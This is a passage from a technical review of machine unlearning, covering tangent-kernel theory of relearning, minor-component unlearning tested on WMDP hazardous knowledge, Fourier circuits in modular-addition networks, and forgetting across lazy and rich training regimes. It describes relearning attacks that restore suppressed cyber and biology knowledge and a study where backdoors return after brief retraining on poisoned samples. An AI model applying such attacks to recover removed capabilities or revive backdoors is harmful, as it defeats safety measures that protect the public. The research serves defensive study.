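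The choice of control therefore changes the conclusion. Compared with a randomly initialised network with an eigenvalue of 1, which would take 4.6 units, the same quick return would look like evidence of incomplete removal. For a behaviour learned in pretraining, the appropriate control is a model pretrained without it, since that model may have learned many of the same features for other purposes.

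### Overlap between the forget set and the retain set

The kernel also determines how much removal damages behaviour the network should keep. If the output gradients for one forget example and one retain example, g_f and g_r, are each scaled to length 1, the kernel entry for the pair is c, the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A step of length 1 against g_f then lowers the forget output by 1 and the retain output by c. When c = 0.9, the retain output falls almost as much as the forget output.

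Keeping the retain output fixed requires a step at right angles to g_r. The shortest such step that still lowers the forget output by 1 is

−(g_f − c·g_r)/(1 − c²)

and its length is 1/√(1 − c²). That is 2.29 for c = 0.9 but only 1.005 for c = 0.1. With many retain examples, the step must be at right angles to all their gradients. If g_f is a combination of those gradients, no such step exists, and a linear network cannot change the forget output without changing at least one retain output.

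Rich training could lower c by giving two unrelated tasks separate features, or raise it by leading many examples to rely on one shared rule. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used kernel overlap to derive that removing a backdoor completely requires an unlearning task that aligns with the backdoor task and is orthogonal to the ordinary one. They also retrained models in which earlier defences had lowered the backdoor's success rate. A few epochs on data with a small number of poisoned samples raised that rate above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same retraining.

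### Closed-form forgetting

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, calculated the unlearning step for whole datasets. They linearised an image classifier around its pretrained weights, assuming that fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. With squared error, the final weights can then be solved for exactly, both with and without the forget set, and the unlearning step is the difference between the two solutions. The formula removes from each forget gradient the part in the span of the retain gradients, then takes a weighted sum of the remainders. With one example of each kind, this is the step of length 1/√(1 − c²), multiplied by the required change in output. That change brings the forget output to the value that a network trained only on the retain set would give, which may differ from the output before training. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*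 (2019), by the same researchers, had also needed a quadratic loss for its exact result.

Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of pretrained network on 500 images from five classes and removed 25 images of one class. They added random noise after the calculated step to cover errors in the linear approximation. An older method that relied on noise alone had to add so much that it damaged performance on the retain set. The kernel method avoided most of this damage and did better on relearning time, the number of passes through the full data before the loss on the forgotten images returned to its original level. However, the calculated weights did not match those reached by ordinary training, so the researchers added a geometric correction. The method's memory use also grows with the square of the number of retained examples, which kept the experiments small.

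### Later training on other data

An unlearned behaviour can return even if later training includes none of the forgotten examples. In the example with two gradients, the plain step against g_f lowers the retain output by c. Training on the retain example alone repairs that damage with a step of length c along g_r, which raises the forget output by c². This reverses 81% of the unlearning when c = 0.9 and 1% when c = 0.1. The longer step leaves the retain output unchanged, so there is no damage for this training to repair.

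Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, observed this kind of recovery in knowledge-graph embeddings, which store a vector for each entity and relation and use them to score possible facts. Each score depends on only three vectors, so the kernel is easy to calculate. In their linear model, further training on other true facts leaves a fraction s/(λ + s) of the unlearning edit in each direction. The eigenvalue λ is larger for directions that more strongly affect the scores of the new training facts, and s decreases with longer training. A tenth of the edit remains in a direction where λ = 9s, and all of it remains in a direction that does not affect those scores.

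Fazel and colleagues erased a tenth of the facts in a standard dataset from a model, then continued training it on other facts. For comparison, they gave the same further training to a model retrained without the erased facts, since a graph's remaining facts can help a model infer missing ones. With one common type of embedding, a model that had unlearned the facts through an existing method recovered 76% of the erased knowledge beyond what the retrained model recovered. A new method, which chose edits expected to survive later training, reduced this to 37.5%. Both figures come from the training settings that caused the most recovery for each method.

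They also tested projection away from the retain gradients, the idea behind Golatkar and colleagues' method. At similar depths of forgetting, the excess recovery on a ranking score was 0.0250 for plain unlearning, 0.0158 with projection and 0.0111 with the new method. Projection left some recovery because the later data included facts outside the original training set, whose gradients could affect parts of the edit that the retain gradients could not.

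A desired behaviour can fade in the same way. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, derived a bound on forgetting for two-layer lazy networks that learn a sequence of unrelated tasks. One term in the bound grows with the square of the number of training steps and shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves it. Wide networks that stop training early should therefore retain old tasks well, including unwanted ones. But *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that later tasks can overwrite earlier ones in two-layer linear networks across the whole range of regimes, so being lazy does not guarantee retention.

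### Dominant and minor components

In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues applied a linear theory to the internal activity of language models in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded activity in Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the forget set, and used principal component analysis to rank perpendicular directions, called components, by how much the activity varied along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent changed mainly the dominant components. Relearning reversed most of this change, often more than 90%, but much less of the change in the minor components. The pattern was similar for other unlearning methods.

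In their explanation, Xiao and colleagues linearise the model around its weights just before unlearning. The kernel is a matrix that converts a push on one input's internal representation into a shift in another's. They assume that this matrix is approximately κI, a constant times the identity, for every pair of inputs, so a training step on one input shifts the others in the same direction as the push. Some unlearning methods push a representation h towards a random target t, so the push depends on h − t. Since t is unrelated to h, the pushes vary across examples mainly in the directions in which h varies. For methods that act on the model's outputs, a further linear approximation leads to the same result. The average squared change along component k is therefore roughly proportional to σk², the variance of h along that component, which is also its squared singular value up to a constant.

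Relearning uses similar text, so it has the same dominant components. The theory gives the recovered fraction after T steps as

1 − exp(−βσk²T)

where β is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered 99% of its change, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only 4.5%. Xiao and colleagues add that more training may not help an attacker much, because minor components carry details that differ between examples, and the corresponding gradients tend to cancel out when averaged.

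The kernel assumption is much stronger than assuming lazy training. Taken literally, it means that a step on a forget example shifts the representation of every retain example equally, so it cannot explain selective forgetting. Xiao and colleagues use it only to show how change and recovery scale with variance, and argue that moderate departures from it would not alter the pattern. Their measurements support the predicted ordering of the components more directly than they support the exact exponential formula.

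The theory also assumes linearity only for the unlearning and relearning steps. The original training could have been lazy or rich, so the theory does not directly predict which regime makes removal last. Indirectly, it suggests that if rich training concentrates a behaviour in a few high-variance directions, standard unlearning should suppress it easily and relearning should restore it quickly, which is the reverse of what the optimistic hypothesis predicts.

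### Unlearning through minor components

Xiao and colleagues used the theory to design Minor Component Unlearning. Before calculating the unlearning loss, it subtracts the activity's average direction and leading principal components, so that the loss acts mainly on what remains. They added it to existing methods and tested the combined methods on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and biology from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and on questions about the dates of twentieth-century events. After unlearning all the material, they retrained each model on 80% of it and measured accuracy on the other 20%.

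The strongest baseline combined MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks away from their original directions, with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes common directions from the weight updates. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that each model assigned to the correct answer.

| Questions | Original model | Baseline: unlearned | Baseline: relearned | With minor components: unlearned | With minor components: relearned |
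|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates | 68.4 | 32.7 | 39.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

General knowledge scores were similar with and without the addition. The models in the table started relearning from different accuracies, so Xiao and colleagues also compared versions with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning. On cybersecurity, relearning raised the baseline from 23.6% to 38.9% and the version with minor components from 23.9% to 32.6%. On biology, the baseline reached 29.6% after relearning, and the version with minor components reached 25.4%.

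Much of the durability came from CIR. With MLP Breaking alone, the model returned to 55.8% on cybersecurity after relearning, close to the original model. Adding only the minor-component method reduced this to 52.0%, adding only CIR to 37.2%, and adding both to 31.6%. CIR fits the theory because it steers updates away from directions that relearning reverses quickly. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, did better on cybersecurity when added to the same baseline, at 28.5%, but worse on the other two datasets.

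Xiao and colleagues tested the theory more directly by varying which directions their method removed from the loss. On cybersecurity, relearned accuracy was 31.6% when they removed the average direction and the 31 leading components, 36.9% with 32 middle components and 37.6% with 32 random directions. This supports the claim that dominant directions are especially easy to restore. However, the method was sensitive to some choices. On biology, removing only two directions gave a relearned accuracy of 36.7%, worse than the baseline's 29.7%.

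The advantage also held under an attack that trained the model to reproduce its original internal activity. On cybersecurity, the attack raised accuracy from 25.8% to 28.7% with the minor-component method and from 19.1% to 35.8% with the baseline. In two other language models, the method reduced the rise in accuracy after ordinary relearning on all three datasets, although in one model the rise on biology fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points.

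### Large updates

The leading error in a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so the step of length 2.29 for overlapping gradients has about five times the error of a step of length 1 in the same direction. Linear theory is therefore least reliable where the forget set and the retain set overlap most.

Unlearning itself can make the updates grow. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, analysed repeated unlearning requests in a linear model. In directions where the forget loss curves more strongly than the weighted retain loss, each request can multiply the existing displacement by at least 1 + ρ, for some positive ρ. With ρ = 0.1, fifty such requests multiply it by more than 100. The growth must eventually stop for the network to stay useful. Shi and colleagues argue that stopping it either limits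 later forgetting or partly reverses earlier forgetting, and they observed both failures in image classifiers.

Even for moderate edits, exact calculations can be noticeably better than linear ones. Fazel and colleagues used a linear model to predict how later training would move the embeddings, but they calculated the resulting scores exactly because the shifts were too large for a reliable linear estimate. The exact calculation improved their predictions of which facts would return and reduced the recovery. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026), which uses the tangent kernel to guide unlearning, notes that practical networks' predictions generally differ from the kernel's.

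In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) found that unlearning progresses nonlinearly along the paths between original and unlearned models. Their results also suggest that most approximate methods reach a different internal solution from retraining. A large update can change the kernel K, either by destroying the features that would speed up relearning or by building new ones. The equation dr/dt = −Kr still holds at each moment, but predicting the speed of relearning then requires measuring K after unlearning and tracking how it changes.

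## Modular arithmetic experiments on where rules and memorised exceptions are stored

The theory of relearning describes a behaviour by the directions it occupies in a network, without specifying what those directions compute. Researchers know what networks trained on modular addition compute, so they can look for that computation in the weights, delete parts of it and see what fails. They can also give some training examples wrong answers, so that a network has to memorise these exceptions as well as learn the rule, and then check whether the rule and the exceptions are stored in different neurons.

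### The Fourier solution

Addition modulo p can be done by rotation. If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding a number means turning by its angle, and a full turn leads back to the start, so sums wrap around at p. Networks use several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*).

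The network first converts each input into the cosine and sine of its angle. With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The middle layers then multiply these values to obtain the angle of the sum:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

For 3 + 5 this gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, which is also the cosine for the number 1. A similar formula gives the sine. Finally, the output layer scores each candidate answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 if c is the correct remainder and smaller otherwise. These are the scores for 3 + 5 when p = 7:

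| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but adding the other two widens its lead from 0.38 to 3.5. With p = 113, frequency 1 alone would give a lead of less than 0.002. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied combined five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the number one above it would score about −2.

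No single neuron can do the multiplication without producing unwanted terms. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) writes out the calculation for a two-layer network whose hidden neurons square their input. When a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) and squares it, one of the resulting terms is in cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ). Multiplying this term by an output weight of cos(wc + φ + ψ) cancels the phases φ and ψ and leaves ½ cos w(a + b − c), the score the network needs. The other terms still depend on φ or ψ, so they cancel out across many neurons with different phases.

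He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, compare how a network does modular addition to a majority vote among noisy neurons. In their network of 512 neurons with p = 23, each neuron ended up with one frequency, the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies, and the phases within each frequency group were spread almost evenly. They also proved, for a simplified version of training, that frequencies compete inside each neuron. The frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best-aligned phases wins, so the random initial weights determine which neuron carries which frequency.

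The rule therefore uses few frequencies but many neurons. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the connections from 512 hidden neurons to the outputs used only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. But 433 of the neurons each responded mainly to one of those frequencies, 44 of them to frequency 14.

### Removing frequencies from a trained network

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on these frequencies by deleting them from its outputs. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The network was already almost perfect, so the gain mattered little in practice, but it indicates that the other frequencies held only interference. In a stricter test, they removed the ten directions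 from the hidden layer's activity. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Ten directions out of 512 were enough to suppress the skill completely. But this network had no other skill to damage, and the researchers could find the directions only because they had already worked out the solution.

Early in training, the same deletion of the key frequencies barely changed the training loss, because the network was relying on memory. Later, the deletion raised the training loss more and more, although the loss without it stayed flat and test accuracy had not yet risen. The network was replacing memorised answers with the rule while its outputs on the training examples looked the same.

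### Separating exceptions from the rule

Adding wrong labels to the training data lets researchers measure memorisation and rule learning separately, because the two give the same answer on every correctly labelled example. Doshi and colleagues trained networks of 500 neurons with a squaring activation on half of all sums modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, a network learned nearly all the wrong labels and still answered nearly all unseen sums correctly.

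To find out which neurons stored the rule and which stored the memorised exceptions, they measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on one frequency. They used the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the frequency components divided by the square of the sum of their squares. A higher value means more concentration, so four components of (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1, while four equal components give 1/4. The neurons fell into two groups, one strongly periodic and one not.

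Doshi and colleagues then pruned neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels it had memorised, while its accuracy on unseen sums and correctly labelled training examples stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, the network lost the rule first and kept the exceptions for longer. In this setting, pruning the least periodic neurons could remove memorised examples with little damage to the rule.

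Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, obtained a different result in harsher conditions. They used p = 113, up to 80% wrong labels and ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. At the highest noise levels, the networks failed on unseen sums and appeared not to have learned the rule. Liu and Lu then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and removed all other frequencies from its input and output weights. The filtered network answered unseen sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training labels had been wrong. A second network, built from the removed parts, still reproduced much of the noise but contributed little to the rule.

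Selecting whole neurons to keep helped when the noise was light, but far less than filtering did. Liu and Lu ranked neurons either by periodicity or by the largest contribution each could make to an output, then kept the set that did best on a separate group of correctly labelled sums. Filtering only the selected neurons also gave a worse network than filtering all of them, so the discarded neurons must have carried part of the rule. They conclude that rule and noise are entangled within neurons.

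### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from what pruning had to achieve. Doshi and colleagues' network already answered unseen sums correctly, so pruning only had to remove the exceptions without harming the rule. Liu and Lu's networks failed on unseen sums under heavy noise, so pruning had to make a hidden rule strong enough to determine the answer, and any noise left in the remaining neurons could prevent this.

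Liu and Lu also found that as noise increased, fewer neurons were strongly periodic and the best set of neurons for the rule became smaller. This suggests an explanation that fits both studies: the rule may be stored in neurons' strongest frequencies and the exceptions in their other frequencies. At moderate noise, many neurons may consist almost entirely of their strongest frequency or almost entirely of the others, so a researcher can sort them into rule neurons and exception neurons. At heavy noise, the same neurons may store both, so the rule can be separated from the exceptions only by splitting individual neurons by frequency.

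The activation function also matters. When Liu and Lu replaced ReLU with squaring after training, accuracy on unseen sums held steady or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. The memorised exceptions evidently relied more on the exact shape of ReLU than the rule did. But filtering also improved networks trained with squaring neurons from the start, so periodic neurons can contain interference under either activation. The studies also differed in loss function, weight decay and training length, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the activation.

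The separation was incomplete even in the cleaner case. Doshi and colleagues found that, with little or no weight decay, the less periodic neurons also help cancel the unwanted terms that squaring produces. Pruning them raised the training loss even where accuracy on unseen sums did not fall.

### How regularisation treats the exceptions

Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, largely determines whether the exceptions survive. In the experiments of Doshi and colleagues, a network trained with weight decay at 15 learned none of the wrong labels and gave the true answers to those sums. Almost all its neurons had become periodic. With weight decay at 20, the network learned the rule perfectly but then lost it, because its weights kept shrinking towards zero. This collapse occurred only with adaptive optimisers.

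Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output and learns how much weight to give it, can also make a network ignore wrong labels. The less periodic neurons, which memorise those labels, remained in place but contributed less to the output. Strong weight decay eliminated these neurons, although its effect is hard to distinguish from that of batch normalisation by looking at outputs alone. In a three-layer ReLU network, however, batch normalisation left the memorised exceptions in the outputs.

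A network trained with an intermediate weight decay of 5 gave the wrong label for some of the corrupted sums and the true answer for others. When Doshi and colleagues pruned its most periodic neurons, it gave the wrong label for more of them. The network had memorised more exceptions than its outputs showed, but the rule had been overriding them. Removing one behaviour can therefore bring out another without further training.

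### A rule hidden in networks that fail

Memorised exceptions can also hide the rule. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of all sums modulo 97. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy on unseen sums ended at 0.40%, below the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then read off each neuron's strongest frequency and the phases of its weights, and built a new network from these values alone. It used square waves for the input weights and cosines for the output weights, all of the same height. The new network answered 95.8% of the unseen sums correctly, averaged over 15 runs.

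This accuracy depended on the learned phases. The method imposes waves on every neuron, but when Swaroop applied it to random weights, accuracy stayed at about 1%. In strongly periodic neurons, the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, as the Fourier solution requires, even in networks that never generalised.

The 95.8% figure comes from the end of long training runs in which the network never grokked. Swaroop also examined networks at the moment they first fitted 99% of their training labels. Without label noise, a network at this stage answered none of the unseen sums correctly, but a network rebuilt from its phases answered 85% correctly. With 30% label noise, the rebuilt network answered 68% correctly. Some of this accuracy came from making all the waves equally high. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases, the rebuilt networks answered only 37% to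 63% correctly. Training had therefore found much of the rule's structure by that stage but had not yet evened out the heights of the waves.

To explain this early structure, He and colleagues propose that frequencies already compete inside each neuron while the network memorises, although the examples missing from the training set disturb the competition. Weight decay later removes the remaining noise and sharpens the winning frequencies. This supports the view that feature learning begins well before test accuracy rises, which is part of the dispute over grokking as a change of regime.

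Extraction can also miss a rule that is present. Swaroop applied the same method to networks with tanh neurons, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1. These networks had learned modular addition almost perfectly, but their rebuilt versions scored below 1% because their phases followed a slightly different relation. Someone who used the failed extraction as a test for leftover knowledge would have wrongly concluded that these networks lacked the rule.

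### The same rule on 154 or 254 neurons

In November 2026, *Grokking Can Be Steered* showed that the task does not determine how many neurons the Fourier solution spreads across. Its main network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learns addition modulo 31. The researchers measured the spread by applying the participation ratio to the strength of each first-layer neuron's outgoing weights. Under ordinary training with the Adam optimiser, the ratio was about 0.60, equivalent to 154 equally strong neurons, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused.

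The paper traces this concentration to how training divides credit among neurons, where a neuron's credit is the size of the gradient on its incoming weights. The researchers rescaled these gradients at every step to give all first-layer neurons equal credit, without changing the direction of any neuron's gradient. Participation rose to 0.99, or 254 neurons. Training loss stayed within a few per cent of its original value, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. The paper's checks indicated that both networks used the Fourier solution.

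The second network spreads the computation more evenly than the first, but less evenly than its outgoing weights suggest. Measured by how much deleting each neuron changed the correct answer's score, participation was 0.42 with ordinary training and 0.80 with equal credit, equivalent to about 108 and 205 of the layer's 256 neurons.

With equal credit, the network used more neurons, but each neuron mixed frequencies less. The share of a neuron's input power at its strongest frequency rose from 67% in the ordinary network to 88%. The equal-credit network as a whole still relied on more frequencies. Keeping only the eight strongest of the 15 possible frequencies preserved 86% accuracy in that network, compared with 97% in the ordinary one.

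Under ordinary training, the concentration developed during the delay before generalisation. Participation was at least 0.997 when the network first fitted its training data, at about epoch 100. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and it changed little afterwards. Learning the rule does not require this concentration, since the network with equal credit learned the same rule without it.

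### How weight decay empties neurons

Much of the concentration comes from how Adam handles weight decay. In the main experiments, the optimiser adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the total. Suppose the training loss pulls on one neuron's weight with strength 10 and on another's with strength 0.1, while decay pulls on both with strength 1. Decay makes up 9% of the combined pull on the first weight but 91% on the second. Adam gives both weights a step of similar size, so the second weight's step mostly shrinks it. The training loss usually pulls even less on a smaller weight, and the neuron stops contributing.

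*Grokking Can Be Steered* tested this explanation with two interventions. When the researchers left the gradients alone and adjusted only each neuron's decay, participation again reached 0.99. When they equalised the gradients but adjusted the decay in the same proportion, participation stayed at 0.57. This indicates that participation depended on the balance between credit and decay rather than on equal gradients.

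AdamW applies weight decay separately, after the rescaling, and its participation was already 0.91 under ordinary training. Equal credit raised it only to 0.96. Seven other optimisers, run with the same kind of decay as the main network, gave values between 0.47 and 0.61. Nero, which normalises each neuron's gradient separately and used no weight decay, gave 0.99. The effect also appeared in a language model with 30 million weights, where Adam left 24% of the feed-forward units nearly unused, compared with 1.3% after the researchers balanced the decay and 0.9% with AdamW.

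The number of neurons with strong weights differs from the number the network needs. The researchers removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. They could reduce the Adam network to 70 neurons and the AdamW network to 77 before test accuracy fell below 95%. The two networks have very different participation ratios but almost the same minimum size. With equal credit under Adam, the minimum was 155. So the choice between Adam and AdamW mainly changed how many redundant neurons stayed active, while equal credit also made the rule harder to compress.

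### Deletion, pruning and a new task

The two kinds of network have different strengths. In the table, "concentrated" means ordinary training with Adam and "spread" means equal credit. The first two rows give average test accuracy as the researchers deleted from 0% to 80% of the neurons.

| Test | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy under random deletion | 67% | 77% |
| Accuracy when the strongest neurons go first | 33% | 58% |
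| Most harmful deletions needed to push accuracy below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of weakest neurons removable with accuracy still at 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs needed to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

The spread network tolerates damage better because it depends less on any small group of neurons. The concentrated network is easier to prune because many of its neurons do almost nothing. Those nearly unused neurons also help it learn subtraction, which uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently. A network with random initial weights needed 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, so earlier training on addition helped only the concentrated network. In a repeat of the experiment, the researchers removed the nearly unused neurons before training the concentrated network on subtraction, and its learning time rose from 652 to 1,204 epochs. Those neurons therefore account for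 about two-thirds of its advantage over the spread network.

The advantage depended on the new task. Both networks learned a + b + 7 in a little over 200 epochs, because it only requires relabelling the outputs, while a network starting from random weights took 1,356. Both took longer than an untrained network to learn multiplication.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* measured accuracy immediately after removing neurons, as did Doshi and colleagues, and neither retrained the network on what it had lost. A network that fails after losing 23 neurons might quickly relearn the rule with the other 233. The results show how easily the rule can be suppressed and, in the label-noise experiments, what else gets worse, but not how quickly the network would relearn it.

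The subtraction test involves further training on a new task, but it still matters for the design of relearning tests. If a concentrated network quickly relearned a deleted rule, its idle neurons could be the reason, even if no trace of the old rule survived.

### What determines the location

The frequencies come from feature learning, since a standard network's initial features lack them. How a network learns them has little effect on the resulting features. *Grokking vs. Learning* found the same Fourier features in networks that grokked and networks that learned steadily from smaller initial weights. Their average inverse participation ratios were close, at 0.43 and 0.53. Doshi and colleagues similarly found that a lazier starting set-up barely changed how periodic a three-layer network's input weights were, although its output weights became more periodic.

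The evidence that the regime determines how compactly a network stores those features is weaker. *Grokking vs. Learning* pruned the smallest weights in each layer and calculated a compressibility score, 1/(1 − A), where A is the average accuracy over all levels of pruning. An average accuracy of 0.8 gives a score of 5, and 0.96 gives 25. Among networks that learned steadily, smaller initial weights made the networks more compressible but raised the training loss. In the most extreme case, which used ten times the usual weight decay, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5%. That was about five times the compression achieved in networks that had grokked.

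These results favour the hypothesis, since smaller initial weights usually make training richer. However, the trade-off disappeared when the batch size, the number of examples per training step, increased from 64 to 200. It was also absent in a second task, classifying simulated magnets as ordered or disordered. In the most compressed networks, the Fourier structure had begun to break down, so their solution was no longer quite the same one in a more compact form.

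The optimiser and weight decay affect the number of participating neurons more than the scale of the initial weights does. *Grokking Can Be Steered* multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.5 to 4. Participation stayed between 0.59 and 0.61 under ordinary training and at 0.99 or above with equal credit, so changing how training shares out credit had a large effect at every scale. This is not a clean test of laziness, because the paper did not measure the tangent kernel and the scale of the initial weights controls the regime less reliably under adaptive optimisers.

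The first link in the hypothesis therefore holds for the directions a network uses, but mostly fails for the number of neurons that carry them. Where memorised exceptions end up also depends on the amount of noise, the activation and the regularisation. The location can also change after a network has learned the rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* switched a concentrated network to equal credit after it had grokked, and participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs while test accuracy stayed above 98%. A count of active neurons at the time of removal may therefore reflect the most recent optimiser settings more than the regime in which the network first learned the behaviour.

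## Experiments that vary the regime and measure forgetting

The modular arithmetic experiments show where networks store a rule, but they give little evidence about whether the rule survives further training. Other researchers have set the regime deliberately, by rescaling a network's output, replacing the network with its linear approximation or freezing its hidden layer. They then measured how much of a learned behaviour disappeared.

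### Forgetting at different levels of richness

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained residual networks on sequences of image-classification tasks. One benchmark, Split-CIFAR10, divides the ten classes of a standard set of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. The network trains on each task for five passes through its data and never returns to it. Networks trained this way tend to lose the ability to do earlier tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

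The researchers controlled richness by dividing the network's output by a number γ0, which ranged from near zero for lazy training to 1 for rich training. They also multiplied the learning rate by γ0² so that the output initially changed at the same speed at every setting.

Researchers usually measure forgetting by the number of points by which accuracy falls, but this favours networks that learned little to begin with. A network that drops from 100% to 80% loses 20 points, while one that drops from 40% to 30% loses only 10, although it has lost a larger share of what it learned. Graldi and colleagues therefore defined a forgetting rate, which averages the relative loss over all tasks except the last:

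forgetting rate = average of (best accuracy − final accuracy) / best accuracy

The two networks in the example have forgetting rates of 20% and 25%.

On Split-CIFAR10, forgetting stayed low for γ0 up to about 0.1 and rose sharply above that. The change in the network's internal features during later tasks followed almost the same curve. Final average accuracy over the five tasks was highest near γ0 = 0.1 at every width tested. Networks with smaller values learned each task less well, and networks with larger values forgot more. When the researchers trained on all ten classes together, richer training was always better.

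The rise may be sharp partly because of the learning rate. Graldi and colleagues note that a learning rate proportional to γ0² suits lazy networks but may be too large for rich ones, though they did not test this.

They also derived an equation for forgetting that holds in every regime. For two tasks and squared error, the loss on the first task changes during training on the second at the rate

−Σ Δ₁K₁₂Δ₂

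Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the errors on an old and a new example, K₁₂ is the tangent kernel entry for the two examples, and the sum runs over all such pairs. Lazy training keeps K₁₂ fixed but does not make it small, so a lazy network can still forget heavily if the tasks overlap and conflict, as *From Lazy to Rich* shows for linear networks. K₁₂ can also change as a rich network learns the second task.

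### Width and task similarity

Earlier studies disagreed about whether wider networks forget less. Graldi and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the output scales with width. Under the standard scaling, wider networks train more lazily, and they forgot less. When the scaling kept the amount of feature learning constant (γ0 = 1), extra width did not reduce forgetting.

The two rules coincide at a width of 64 in the experiments. The rules' definitions imply that a network of width N under the standard rule is equivalent to one with γ0 = √(64/N) under the other. At a width of 4,096, γ0 is 0.125, which is close to the range where forgetting is low. Longer training reduced the benefit of width because it gave the features more time to change.

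Laziness does not fully explain the effect of width on forgetting. When γ0 was fixed at a value below the threshold, wider networks still forgot less. The researchers found no matching change in how width affected feature movement, and they leave the discrepancy for future work.

The threshold also depends on how similar the tasks are. To vary similarity, Graldi and colleagues scrambled a chosen fraction of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, differently for each task. When the tasks had more pixels in common, the features changed less at every value of γ0, forgetting began to rise at a larger γ0, and the best γ0 moved towards 1.

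In some experiments with many classes per task, such as five tasks of 40 classes each, forgetting fell again once γ0 was large enough. The features learned on the first task were apparently useful for later tasks and hardly changed afterwards. The researchers call this a pretraining effect, in which a network learns richly at first and then becomes effectively lazy. High richness therefore causes heavy forgetting mainly when new tasks require new features.

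### Why forgetting is not the same as removal

These experiments measure whether unrelated later training erases a behaviour. The later training uses no forget set or retain set, so a network in the rich regime that loses old tasks quickly will lose useful skills along with unwanted ones.

A network may also forget a task heavily and still relearn it quickly. Each task in Split-CIFAR10 had its own readout, which stayed unchanged while the network trained on other tasks. Accuracy on an old task therefore fell because the shared features changed from the ones its readout had learned to use. The new features might still separate the two old classes, in which case a little training of the readout would restore the skill. But the later tasks might instead have destroyed the distinction, which would make relearning slow, and the forgetting rate could be the same in both cases.

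The richest networks could thus forget the most and relearn the fastest. A test of this would retrain networks with different values of γ0 on the first task and compare each with a control that had the same γ0 but had trained only on the later tasks.

### Subtracting a task vector

A more deliberate way to remove a skill is to subtract a task vector, τ = θ* − θ0, where θ0 are the pretrained weights and θ* are the weights after fine-tuning on the task. Subtracting the whole vector from the fine-tuned model restores the pretrained model, whatever the training regime. A harder test is to subtract a multiple of τ from the pretrained model, which should reduce the skill below its pretrained level.

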